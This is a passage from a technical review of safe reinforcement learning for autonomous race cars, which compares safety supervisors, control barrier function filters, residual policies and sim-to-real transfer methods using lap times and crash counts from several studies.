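While the car drives, the supervisor predicts the state each command would lead to and checks whether it is in the kernel. If it isn't, a pure pursuit controller takes over for that step. Pure pursuit is a geometric method that steers towards a point further along a given line, here the centre of the track. The kernel guarantees that a safe steering angle exists, but pure pursuit may not choose it, and the paper describes no check of the replacement command.

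Each time the supervisor intervenes, the learner's episode ends with a reward of −1. There is no other reward, so the policy gets the highest possible return, zero, by never triggering the supervisor. Speed is not rewarded, but the policy controls only the steering, and the car drives at a constant 2 m/s.

The real car started from a random network and trained for two laps, or about 800 steps, without crashing. This is about 80 seconds of driving, but the session took around ten minutes because the car stopped every 20 steps to update its policy. The supervisor intervened often at first and much less after about 400 steps.

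The researchers then removed the supervisor and compared the policy trained with it to one trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. On the real training track, the supervisor-trained policy took 32.5 seconds per lap and the simulation-trained policy took 35.5. Both drove at the same set speed, so the gain came mostly from weaving less and taking a shorter path, 61.6 m instead of 65.7 m. The supervisor-trained policy also completed laps on a second, smaller track at 1.5 m/s. The paper's table lists 10.1 seconds for its 17.3 m lap, which is too short a time at that speed. The 1.5-second lead over the simulation-trained policy reported in the text implies a more plausible 11.3 seconds.

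The paper attributes the better driving to training on the real car. But the supervised policy also drove more smoothly in the simulator, where the other policy was trained. Its average steering angle there was 0.03 radians, compared with 0.30 for the other policy. The other policy was trained with different rewards, for progress and for completing laps, which could explain part of the result.

### Extending the kernel to 6 m/s

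A turn that is safe at 2 m/s can make the car slide at 6 m/s. *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing* (Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht, 2023) used a friction coefficient of 0.523. At that grip, the minimum turning radius is 0.78 m at 2 m/s and 7.0 m at 6 m/s. The researchers therefore added 30 combinations of speed and steering angle to the kernel, all within the grip limit. This gave between 225 and 559 million states on each of four tracks, and the program classified about 44 per cent of them as safe.

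In a test of the supervisor, a simulated car received completely random commands for 50 laps of each track. The supervisor replaced about three quarters of the commands, and the car never crashed. However, the simulated car obeys nearly the same equations as the supervisor's model, so the test does not show what would happen if the real tyres or floor differed from that model.

Learning with the supervisor took only 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving at ten steps a second. The resulting policies completed more of their laps than policies trained without it, but their laps were slower. Evans and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation.

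### Correcting a controller that can already drive

Hildisch and colleagues start with a conventional controller that can already lap the track, and train a residual policy to correct it. The car receives the sum of the two commands:

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + u_{\text{RL}}, \qquad u = (\text{steering angle},\ \text{speed})$$

The base controller can steer up to 0.42 radians either way and request up to 10 m/s. The policy can change the steering by at most 0.15 radians and the speed by between −0.5 and +2 m/s. If the policy steers the car off its line, the base controller can steer back by nearly three times as much. The limits protect the car less well against excess speed. If the base controller requests 3 m/s in a bend with a one-metre radius, the policy can raise this to 5 m/s, far above the 3.1 m/s at which the better tyres start to slide.

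The system needs a map of the track, a planned racing line, and the car's position, which it estimates from lidar and inertial measurements. It interrupts the policy after a boundary violation or when the car's heading differs from the racing line by more than the heading filter allows. This limit starts at 30 degrees, loosens after clean laps, and tightens after violations. It reaches its maximum of 90 degrees once the car has had 21 more clean laps than violations.

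This heading filter reacts to what the car is doing, whereas the viability kernel checks where a command would lead. The filter cannot keep the car on the track, but it can make leaving less dangerous. If a car runs wide at 4 m/s and the barrier is parallel to the line, the car approaches the barrier at 2 m/s when it points 30 degrees away from the line, and at 4 m/s when it points straight at the barrier. The smaller angle gives the base controller more time to turn the car away in the space between the marked track and the barrier.

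After an interruption, the base controller drives alone until the car is pointing along the racing line again. Then the policy resumes and a new episode begins, so nobody has to reset the car.

The learner receives a penalty of 10 for the interruption. The program also lowers the stored rewards of the last ten steps, which cover one second of driving:

$$r_{-j} \leftarrow r_{-j} - 10\cdot\frac{10-j}{10}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, 9$$

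Here *j* counts back from the failure, so the final step loses 10, the one before it loses 9, and the earliest of the ten loses 1. A step at 4 m/s normally earns 4, so the last six steps before a failure have negative rewards. The critic can then link the failure to a fast corner entry half a second earlier without propagating the low value back one step at a time.

### Faster laps and more boundary violations

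Hildisch and colleagues tried the method with three base controllers on their 41-metre track. MAP, the fastest, is a pursuit controller that accounts for tyre slip, which ordinary pure pursuit does not. Follow-the-gap steers towards openings that the lidar detects. The table gives the best lap and the number of boundary violations before each car had completed 20 clean test laps.

| Base controller | Best lap alone (s) | Best lap with correction (s) | Violations alone | Violations with correction | Training (min) |
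|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 10.41 | 9.26 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pure pursuit | 12.06 | 9.81 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Follow-the-gap | 13.58 | 10.88 | 1 | 7 | 35 |

Each correction was trained on a single battery charge. With MAP, the car reached speeds above 6.5 m/s and beat the base controller's best lap within ten minutes of training. The end-to-end policy needed three charges to reach its 9.65-second lap.

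The researchers trained the MAP correction three times in each of three settings: on the better tyres, on the more slippery ones, and on a second track 34 metres long. All nine policies beat MAP alone's best lap by 4 to 11 per cent. Five completed their test without leaving the track. The other four had nine violations between them, while MAP alone had none. Most violations were slight corner cuts, so the extra speed did little harm on this course, but it might do more on a track with walls at the corners.

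The corrections also depended on the track. When the researchers moved the three policies to the second track without more training, the cars left it 1, 14 and 7 times, and the researchers stopped two of the tests early. After another battery charge of training, the cars left the track 2, 0 and 2 times.

Hildisch and colleagues count violations during training only in an appendix, for simulated runs of the end-to-end learner. In the last three minutes of a 40-minute run, the full method averaged 2.2 violations and 16.0 laps, or about one violation every seven laps. Without the lowered rewards it averaged 2.0 violations, so lowering the rewards did not noticeably reduce violations at this stage. These runs had no base controller, and the counts leave out the first 37 minutes, so they can't show how often the real car left the track while learning its corrections. The researchers suggest adding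 a filter that uses a model of the car, such as the one in Evans and colleagues' racing study.

### Slowing the approach to an obstacle

A control barrier function gives a filter a gradual rule instead of a table of safe states. It is a function *h* of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to an obstacle. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\beta h$$

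where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes and β is a positive constant. The closer the car gets, the more slowly it may approach. If β is 2 per second, a car 1 m from the obstacle may approach at up to 2 m/s, and one 25 cm away at up to 0.5 m/s. If the car keeps to this rule exactly, the distance never reaches zero.

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, applied this to a physical F1TENTH car. At each step, their filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the policy requested:

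$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac12 (u-u_{\text{RL}})^\top P\,(u-u_{\text{RL}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) + \beta h(x) \ge 0$$

The matrix *P* sets how much a change in steering counts against a change in speed. The filter can therefore adjust a command slightly, whereas the kernel-based supervisor rejects it outright. (The full version of the rule also handles commands that affect the distance only indirectly, through the car's acceleration or rotation.)

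The filter needs a model of the car to predict $\dot h$. Kalaria and colleagues start with a rough model and train a neural network to learn its regular errors. A disturbance observer compares the car's predicted and measured motion and treats the remaining difference as an outside force. The observer can react to sudden changes before the network has learned them.

The real car drove back and forth between two points in a 4.2-metre square arena with a circular hazard zone of radius 0.8 metres in the middle. Its policy had already learned in simulation to reach the points and avoid the walls, but not the hazard. Each method then trained the policy for ten minutes on the real car. The trip times cover the last five minutes, and violations are the average number of time steps per trip in which the car broke a safety constraint.

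| Method | Time per trip (s) | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.42 | 146.1 |
| Filter with learned model errors | 3.42 | 7.33 |
| Filter with disturbance observer | 3.47 | 2.60 |
| Filter with both | 3.37 | 2.07 |

The filters reduced violations by at least 95 per cent, and the car also made faster trips. The differences among the three filters are less certain because Kalaria and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also report no real-car result for a filter with neither improvement, so we can't tell from this test how much the model corrections helped. Even the best filter allowed about two violations per trip, despite a rule that should prevent them all. The car probably averaged less than 2 m/s, judging by the size of the arena, so the test did not cover racing speeds.

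When the filter changes a command, the program stores the command the car carried out, so the data match the car's motion. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), this suits only off-policy learners such as SAC. Kalaria and colleagues used a version of PPO, which assumes that its own policy chose every stored command, so the replacements may have distorted its updates.

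### Falling back on a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl and colleagues use a cautious policy, called the policy prior, as the controller that takes over. This policy has already learned to do the task slowly and safely, either in simulation or from recorded driving. They start the new policy as a copy of the prior and train it to improve.

The system sets a budget *d* for the total safety cost of a drive. Before each step *t*, it allows the new policy's action only if

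$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

The first term is the cost so far. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. An ensemble of models predicts the car's motion, and the estimate rises where the models disagree. Ignoring the discount, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the system would allow an action with an estimated cost of 5 but switch to the cautious policy if the estimate were 7.

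The new policy practises mostly inside the learned models. There, an episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point. If this estimate is 40 and a different safe route would earn 60, the new policy learns to take that route. If no safe route would earn more, it loses nothing by handing over. The kernel-based system applies the same penalty of −1 in both cases.

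Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that:

- the cautious policy stays within the budget on the real system;
- the set of plausible models includes the real system's dynamics;
- the noise in its motion is Gaussian and independent from step to step;
- its motion, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how quickly.

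These assumptions fit a car on a smooth floor better than one on rough ground. When a wheel catches on a root, a tiny difference in position can decide whether the car rolls over, so it is hard to set a useful limit on how quickly the motion changes. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact is not smooth either. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so a single drive can still exceed the allowed cost. In practice, the program estimates uncertainty from an ensemble of neural networks, whose predictions are not guaranteed to include the real dynamics.

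The researchers' real-car test used a prior from simulation and roughly doubled the reward while staying within the safety limit. They then repeated the test with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded real driving, and these five runs also improved while staying within the limit. In both tests, a motion-capture system tracked the car's position with external cameras.

A cautious policy can also be a more useful fallback than an emergency stop. In a simulated navigation task, both kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned faster with a cautious policy that could continue the task than with braking.

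### Filters on rough ground

The kernel-based supervisor needs a map, the car's position on it and a value for the grip. Evans and colleagues tested how accurate the position has to be by adding random errors to it in simulation. When the errors had a standard deviation of 20 cm, the car completed nearly every lap, but at 60 cm most laps ended in a crash. Faster cars tolerated less error.

Rough ground also requires more state variables. Adding the car's roll angle and roll rate, with only 20 values for each, would multiply the size of the kernel by 400. The smallest of the four kernels would grow from 225 million states to 90 billion, or about 90 gigabytes at one byte per state, and it would still not account for bumps or loose soil. *Safety-aware Policy Optimisation for Autonomous Racing* (2021) describes the same difficulties with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, another way to compute safe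 states. The method does not scale to complicated systems, and its guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model.

In a drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the drone broke its limits more often when the safety filter used a less accurate model. The filter plans a short way ahead and accepts a command only if it can still find a safe path afterwards. In a simulation with an accurate model, 0.22 per cent of training steps broke a limit. In a more realistic simulation with added noise and a simplified model, the share rose to between 2.7 and 11.9 per cent, depending on a training penalty. For this second simulation, the researchers assumed a maximum model error less than half the largest they had measured. The task was also different, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

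A filter can work even if its model is inaccurate at first. In simulations by Kalaria and colleagues, the filter with both improvements earned the most reward even though its initial model had errors of up to 50 per cent and a changing wind pushed the robot. *Towards Safety Assured End-To-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* aims to do without accurate mapping by building a barrier function on a vehicle state that a learned model predicts, so the filter depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

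Simpler filters need less information but prevent fewer kinds of failure. HOUND's guard works without a map but cannot prevent collisions. In *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Racing With Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Fu and colleagues use a model of rollovers to limit the speed command. Off-road, a car's base controller might also follow a person's slow lap, but the lap would provide no information about the grip or the ground on either side of it.

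### How much speed a filter costs

Evans and colleagues measured this by having a conventional controller drive a planned racing line with and without their supervisor. The supervisor barely changed the car's speed on the straights but slowed it in the corners, and the difference in lap time grew as the car's top speed rose. They suggest that the slowdown comes from the kernel's time step. The kernel is computed as if the car held each command for 0.2 seconds, but the car receives a new one every 0.1 seconds. A shorter step would need a finer grid and make the kernel too large to compute. Their supervisor also treats any slide as unsafe, so it would rule out the controlled slides that the FastRLAP car learned on a slippery floor.

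Other filtered cars became faster. Kalaria and colleagues' car made quicker trips with a filter than without one, probably because the unfiltered learner made so little progress in ten minutes. They too warn that an overcautious filter would interfere with harmless commands and keep the policy from learning agile driving. Hildisch and colleagues' car beat its base controller, but their heading filter never limits speed while the car is on the track and pointing the right way. This let the policy find faster lines but also allowed the boundary violations.

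In Wendl and colleagues' simulations, making the learner more pessimistic kept it within its limit more reliably but somewhat reduced its performance.

### Policies that cannot drive without the filter

A filter can also hide mistakes from the learner. If it turns every bad command into a good one, the car collects high rewards and the policy has no reason to improve. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight without exceeding limits on its position, speed and angle. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of the filter's correction:

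$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

They then tested each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
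| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the policies flew well with the filter and were almost useless without it. At α = 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, and less than 2 per cent below the best filtered return. But without the filter, every policy broke some limits, even those trained with the largest penalties. The return does not reflect this because the limits cut off the edges of the figure of eight, so a drone must break them to follow it exactly. The researchers recommend keeping the filter on after training.

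They trained the policies in simulation and also flew some of them on a real drone. The best policy trained with the filter had a return of 316, compared with 264 for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. But a policy trained with only a penalty for breaking limits reached 312, so most of this gain did not require a filter during training.

The real F1TENTH car trained with a supervisor did not become dependent in this way, since it completed laps on two tracks after the researchers removed the supervisor. Its reward consisted only of penalties for interventions, which is like having a very large α. But in that study's simulated tests on a track based on Monaco, policies trained with a supervisor crashed on about one lap in twenty when driving alone, compared with about three in ten for policies trained without one.

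Wendl and colleagues also found that, in a simulated race-car task, the new policy handed over to the cautious one less and less often when its practice episodes ended at each takeover. When episodes continued after a takeover, its safety costs stayed high.

A residual policy depends on its base controller because it outputs only a correction. If Hildisch and colleagues' car lost track of its position, the base controller, the correction and the heading filter would all use wrong information. In the F1TENTH supervisor study, the policy steers from 20 lidar distances and needs no map, so it could keep driving if the supervisor lost track of the car's position.

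## Moving the crashes into simulation and earlier data

A learner can also do most of its crashing in a simulator, where a crash takes up only a moment of computing time. Researchers can then run the finished policy on the real car without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer, or they can start from the simulated driving and continue training on the real car. In both cases, how many times the real car crashes depends largely on how much the simulator differs from it.

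### The scale of simulated practice

In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for 20 million steps, with 15,747 collisions, in 48 hours on one desktop computer. At ten steps a second, a real car would have to drive for 23 days without stopping to complete as many steps. If a person took 30 seconds to put the car back after each collision, that would add 131 hours.

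Other researchers needed less computing time. In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues trained on 15 simulated tracks for 2.5 million steps, or about 17 hours of driving, in under 15 minutes. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues ran 400 simulated cars at once for a total of 120 million steps, or about 1,670 hours of driving.

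Trumpp and colleagues also reduced the number of simulated crashes. They start with a conventional controller that can already drive, and remove it gradually:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{base}} + u_{\text{learned}}$$

Here α rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training, after which the network drives alone. The base controller can therefore use the car's exact position, which the simulator provides and the real car never needs. Training with a controller that follows a planned line led to fewer than 1,500 collisions, and training with follow-the-gap led to fewer than 500. Even the lower figure, which is less than one collision every two minutes of driving, would be far too many for 17 hours on a real car.

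Sivashangaran and colleagues gave their learner no penalty for crashing, so when it crashes it loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards. With a reward of at most 5 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that loss can reach 500. They also trained a version with a crash penalty of 1, which drove more slowly and completed one lap on one unfamiliar simulated track and none on another. They conclude that the penalty made it too cautious. But a penalty of 1 is tiny next to a loss of up to 500, so much of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

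### Matching the simulator to the car

A steering servo takes time to turn the wheels. Czechmanowski and colleagues model this delay as

$$\dot\delta = \frac{\delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta}{T_\delta}$$

where δ is the steering angle, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the angle the policy requests, and $T_\delta$ is a time constant. After $T_\delta$ seconds, the wheels have covered 63 per cent of the way to the requested angle. If the constant were 0.1 seconds, a car at 3 m/s would travel 30 cm in that time. A similar equation describes how the wheels reach a requested speed.

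To find the constants and the tyre properties, the researchers recorded 36 minutes of an expert driving the real car, sometimes with its tyres sliding. They then adjusted the simulator until its predictions matched the recordings over stretches of 85 samples, a little under a second.

A policy trained without the delays steered too late on the real car and averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, compared with 5.77 for the policy trained with them. But it strayed off the track less, so leaving out the delays made the car slower but no less safe.

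No simulator matches a car exactly, so researchers often vary the simulated car at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. In each episode, Czechmanowski and colleagues multiply a parameter such as friction by a new random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. A policy that works for all these simulated cars is more likely to work for the real one.

Randomisation makes the policy slower because the policy has to allow for the worst grip it is likely to meet. The maximum speed in a bend varies with the square root of friction. With σ at 0.1, friction is at least 20 per cent below normal in about one episode in 44, and a policy that stays on the track in such an episode must corner 11 per cent more slowly. With σ at 0.02, the same calculation gives 2 per cent. The policy has no memory of earlier steps, so it cannot use them to work out the grip and must corner at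 the reduced speed on every floor.

In the researchers' tests, randomising friction more led to slower laps but less driving off the track. Randomising the car's mass, inertia and other parameters as well made the policies slower and led to more driving off the track. The researchers chose to vary only friction, with σ at 0.02, and concluded that randomisation cannot make up for an inaccurate model.

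Trumpp and colleagues put less effort into making their simulation accurate. They used realistic estimates for the tyres instead of measuring them, added noise to the simulated sensors, and relied on the variety of their 15 tracks. Their policy also worked on a real car.

### Zero-shot results on small cars

The table gives average lap times in the first study, the time for five laps in the second, and lap times averaged over three tracks in the third.

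| Study | Speed on the real track | Learned policy (s) | Conventional controller (s) | Human (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechmanowski and colleagues | about 3 m/s on average | 5.77 | 5.80 | 5.94 |
| Trumpp and colleagues | up to 5.0 m/s | 30.5 | 40.2 | – |
| Sivashangaran and colleagues | up to 2 m/s | 9.27 | 12.59 | 10.56 |

Czechmanowski and colleagues describe their policy as the first learned one to beat an expert human at racing radio-controlled cars. They tested one driver, who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship and had two hours to practise with the car. Over 20 laps each, the policy was on average 0.17 seconds faster, which is more than the variation between laps would explain. The floor was more slippery than the carpet such drivers usually race on, which may have put him at a disadvantage. The policy was only 0.04 seconds faster than the conventional controller,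 a planner that used the same model of the car, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Both relied on external motion-capture cameras for the car's position.

The car in Trumpp and colleagues' study used only its own sensors and had never trained on the track. It took 2.0 seconds (about 7 per cent) longer to drive the five laps than it did in simulation. After 500,000 more simulated steps on a map of that track, the real car's time fell to 28.1 seconds. For each learning method, the researchers tested the best of five trained policies on the real car, so a typical policy might do worse.

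Sivashangaran and colleagues' policy also beat the human, but at no more than 2 m/s. They tested higher speeds on only one corner. At 5 m/s the car ran wide and missed the inside of the bend, though it completed the turn without weaving.

These real-car results are mostly lap times, with little about crashes. Czechmanowski and colleagues, however, measured how far and for how long each driver strayed off the track. By this measure, the policy strayed about a ninth as much as the human but 2.6 times as much as the conventional controller.

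### Policies that worked only in simulation

Czechmanowski and colleagues' main policy outputs an acceleration of at most 5 m/s², so the target wheel speed can change by only 0.25 m/s per step. They also trained a second policy that outputs the target wheel speed directly. The two performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real car the second policy often left the track by more than 20 cm and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

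A learner can also depend on an error in the simulator. In many simulators, a car can swing its wheels from full left to full right in a single step without consequence, and policies that learn to do this weave from side to side on a real track. Sivashangaran and colleagues subtract 2 from the reward whenever the steering jumps from one extreme to the other. They report that this penalty did not change performance in simulation but stopped the weaving on the real car.

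In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno fitted their simulator's tyre model to real data, but none of the policies they trained in it worked on the real car. Their policies output speed commands directly, but so did the one Trumpp and colleagues transferred successfully, so that alone cannot explain the failure.

The real car's earlier training came from real driving instead. The car trained on four tracks for a total of 40 to 60 minutes, then for 15 minutes on a fifth track with 30 to 39 per cent less grip. During training, the program repeatedly reset the least useful units in the networks, because a network that has learned several tracks can lose its ability to learn another.

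After the 15 minutes, the three policies averaged 10.44 seconds per lap, compared with 10.97 for MAP, the conventional controller that Hildisch and colleagues also used. Policies that trained only on the fifth track averaged 10.62 seconds but needed about 50 minutes. The earlier driving therefore saved about 35 minutes on the new track but required a similar amount of practice elsewhere. Any crashes during that practice still happened to a real car. The paper does not report how many there were or how often the operator had to step in.

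Data from the earlier tracks remained useful even on the new floor. When the researchers started the fifth track with an empty replay buffer, the car soon drove as badly as it had at the start of training. Keeping 5,000 varied steps from those tracks in the buffer prevented this.

### Correcting a simulated model with real driving

Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, do not expect a policy from simulation to work on the real car straight away. Their method, Prior-Informed Adaptation (PIA), trains a world model, a set of networks that predict how the car will respond to commands and how much reward will follow. A planner uses these predictions to choose the commands. The training goes like this:

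1. The program trains the world model on simulated driving, with a label on each recording for its source and track.
2. The car drives one episode on the new track, and the program stores the data.
3. The program trains the model again on a mixture of old and new data.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, while the share of old data falls steadily from all of the mixture to half.

At first the model is wrong about the new car or track in ways the program cannot know. The planner therefore marks down plans on which an ensemble of critics disagrees. It gives a plan of *H* steps the score

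$$G = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h(\hat r_h-\lambda u_h)+\gamma^H(\bar Q_H-\lambda u_H)$$

Here $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step *h*, $\bar Q_H$ is the critics' average estimate of the return after the plan ends, $u_h$ is the standard deviation of their estimates, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, if only the last term is counted, with λ at 1 and no discount, a fast plan with an average estimate of 300 and a standard deviation of 30 scores 270. A slower plan with an average of 285 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 280, so the planner chooses it. Once new data bring the critics' estimates for the fast plan closer together, the planner chooses the fast plan instead.

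Remonda and colleagues first tested PIA on Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing game that stood in for the real world. The model had trained on six of the game's tracks, and the tests used three others, one with three levels of grip. A second version also trained on simple simulations of the test tracks, which modeled the car's motion with a few equations. A failure meant that the car left the track or stalled. The table shows miles per failure, averaged over three runs.

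| Test | SAC from scratch | FOWM | PIA | PIA with simple simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | 80.7 | 714.7 | 1,194.3 | 1,233.3 |
| Red Bull Ring | 0.39 | 39.1 | 26.4 | 34.5 |
| Silverstone | 0.28 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 68.8 |
| Silverstone, varying grip | 0.02 | 19.5 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Silverstone, low grip | 0.02 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 25.6 |
| Average | 16.3 | 164.4 | 262.1 | 281.7 |

FOWM is an earlier method with the same kind of penalty. PIA's large lead over it in the averages comes mostly from Indianapolis, one of the easier tracks. Without that track, the averages are 27 miles for FOWM, 30 for PIA, and 44 for PIA with the simple simulations. On the harder tracks, most of the gain therefore came from practising on the test track in simulation beforehand. All three did far better than SAC, which failed about every 30 metres on the low-grip track.

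### What prevented the failures

The researchers also removed parts of PIA. The table gives results from Silverstone.

| Version | Best lap (s) | Failures | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disagreement penalty | 114.54 | 20 | 8.3 |
| With the penalty | 113.16 | 9 | 37.6 |
| Without labels | 112.98 | 29 | 19.1 |
| Without simple simulations | 114.16 | 18 | 34.6 |
| Only the track's shape from them | 113.39 | 14 | 49.7 |
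| Only the car's motion from them | 114.43 | 27 | 17.5 |
| Full version | 112.17 | 11 | 68.8 |

With the penalty, the car drove 4.5 times as far per failure, but the number of failures fell by only a little more than half, from 20 to 9. The measures differ because a failure ends the episode, so a car that fails less also drives further in total. Multiplying the distance per failure by the number of failures gives about 340 miles with the penalty and 170 without. The number of failures is a better guide to how many crashes the penalty would prevent on a real car. The two penalty runs come from a separate comparison, so they are not directly comparable with the full version in the last row.

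The simple simulations helped mainly because they contained the shape of the track. When the researchers hid the shape and kept only the car's motion, there were more failures than with no simple simulations, perhaps because the equations describe the car's motion only roughly.

Domain randomisation helped a little. Remonda and colleagues varied grip, mass, engine torque and inertia in the simple simulations, and combined these simulations with game data from one other track. The distance per failure rose from 11.3 to 13.3 miles, and the best lap time stayed the same. With the randomised simulations alone, the car drove 3.4 miles per failure.

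### Four stages on a full-size race car

Remonda and colleagues then used PIA on a full-size autonomous race car on an oval track. They began with 11 minutes of real driving that needed no learned policy, such as accelerating at full throttle and driving in circles at set speeds. They trained the model on this data and roughly 65 hours of simulated driving. The car practised in four stages of eight episodes, and each stage started with a model trained on all the real data collected so far.

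| Stage | Real data beforehand (min) | Successful episodes | Best valid time (s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 of 8 | none | 11.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 5 of 8 | 51.43 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 39 | 6 of 8 | 50.18 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 44 | 8 of 8 | 49.55 | 15.4 |
| Conventional controller | – | all | 52.47 | 14.3 |

A time was valid only if the car finished without going more than a metre outside the track. In the first stage, the farthest it strayed outside averaged 1.5 metres, so even the three successful episodes produced no valid time.

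The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the chance of success had been the same in the first and last stages, a difference this large in the expected direction would occur about one time in 78. The eight successes in a row are weaker evidence that the final policy is reliable, because a policy that failed in 31 per cent of episodes would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty.

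Ten of the 32 episodes failed, though a failed episode does not necessarily involve a crash. The conventional controller succeeded from its first episode, but the learned controller's best time on this track was about 6 per cent faster.

The researchers also tried PIA with real data alone, but the car's control became erratic and they stopped the test early for safety. Siegert and colleagues' small car did learn from real driving alone, in 50 minutes, but a full-size race car at these speeds cannot safely drive erratically for the first few minutes as a small car can.

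### Loose soil and tall grass

Simulated practice works best when the simulator has to model only a few things accurately. On an indoor floor, these are mainly the tyres, the actuators and the position of the walls. *TADPO* (2026) lists sand, gravel, vegetation and steep slopes among the conditions that make off-road driving hard to model. A wheel spinning in sand digs a hole that changes the force on it, so no single friction value can describe this. Tall grass can register as a solid obstacle on lidar even where a car could drive through it.

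In *WROOM*, Kalaria, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive on forest trails. Their simulator generates a new trail for each episode, with random slopes, bumps, obstacles and tyre properties, but the simulated ground does not give way under the wheels. They first trained a policy that receives the exact height of the ground around the car, then trained a second policy to imitate it using depth images, which the real car can record. In simulation, the second policy averaged 13.5 collisions per run, compared with 91.8 for a policy that learned from depth images directly. The first policy averaged 12.4 collisions with a filter based on a control barrier function and 23.9 without it.

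Even the better policies therefore hit obstacles more than ten times per simulated run. The researchers also tested the policy on the real car on campus trails, but they present only pictures and videos, with no crash count. These show that the policy can drive on a real trail, but not how often it fails there.

Policies transferred directly from simulation have also driven larger vehicles off-road. *TADPO* reports what may be the first learned policy to do this on a full-scale off-road vehicle at high speed and from camera images. *Sim2Dust* (2025) transferred policies to a small rover on granular ground and, for each setting, tested the median of five training runs, which is fairer than testing the best one. But the rover followed a target moving at only 5 to 25 cm/s, so the test provides little evidence about rollovers or hard impacts.

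Some researchers now simulate soft ground. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) runs the same simulated military vehicle on hard ground and on soil that deforms, so any difference in its motion comes from the ground. The paper presents this comparison as its strongest evidence that an off-road controller needs a model that accounts for the type of ground. A height map is not enough because, as *Verti-WM* (2026) points out, a vehicle can respond differently to two surfaces of the same shape.

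Detailed simulation of soil is slow, so *Verti-WM* replaces it with a simulator learned from recordings of real off-road driving. A policy can then practise in the learned simulator without risk to a real car. But if the car never rolled over in the recordings, the simulator has no examples of a rollover to learn from. It would have to extrapolate beyond the car's handling limit, and a policy learning to drive fast would soon exceed that limit.

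PIA could in principle help on rough ground, because it corrects the simulator's errors during real driving. It would suit RACER's car fairly well, since the car's inputs are its own motion and the directions to two checkpoints, which are easy to simulate. Camera images would be harder, as Remonda and colleagues acknowledge. But PIA gained most from knowing the shape of the track in advance. Off-road, the equivalent would be a detailed map of the ground, including the roots and ruts that can trip a car, which is rarely available. PIA's real-world test also took place on one track with one surface, so it did not test changes in the ground.

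### The failures left for the real car

Most of these studies still needed some real driving, and several had failures during it.

| Approach | Real driving for training | Failures reported on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| FastRLAP, three indoor courses | One slow lap each, then practice | 343 collisions |
| RACER | About 20 minutes | 2 |
| Siegert and colleagues, from scratch | About 50 minutes | Not counted |
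| Czechmanowski and colleagues, zero-shot | 36 minutes by a human expert | One rejected policy crashed within ten laps |
| Remonda and colleagues, full-size car | 44 minutes before the last stage | 10 of 32 episodes |

The failures are too different in kind to allow a ranking. FastRLAP's small car could back away from its collisions, while PIA's failures involved a full-size car and sometimes meant only that it strayed too far outside the track.

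For a small car on a smooth floor, a good simulator can probably remove nearly all the crashes of early training, including the hundreds that FastRLAP had. The remaining crashes happen when researchers try a policy on the real car and it fails. Papers rarely count these because they happen while researchers are developing the method, not during a training run. Siegert and colleagues mention their failed transfers in a single sentence and don't say what happened to the car.

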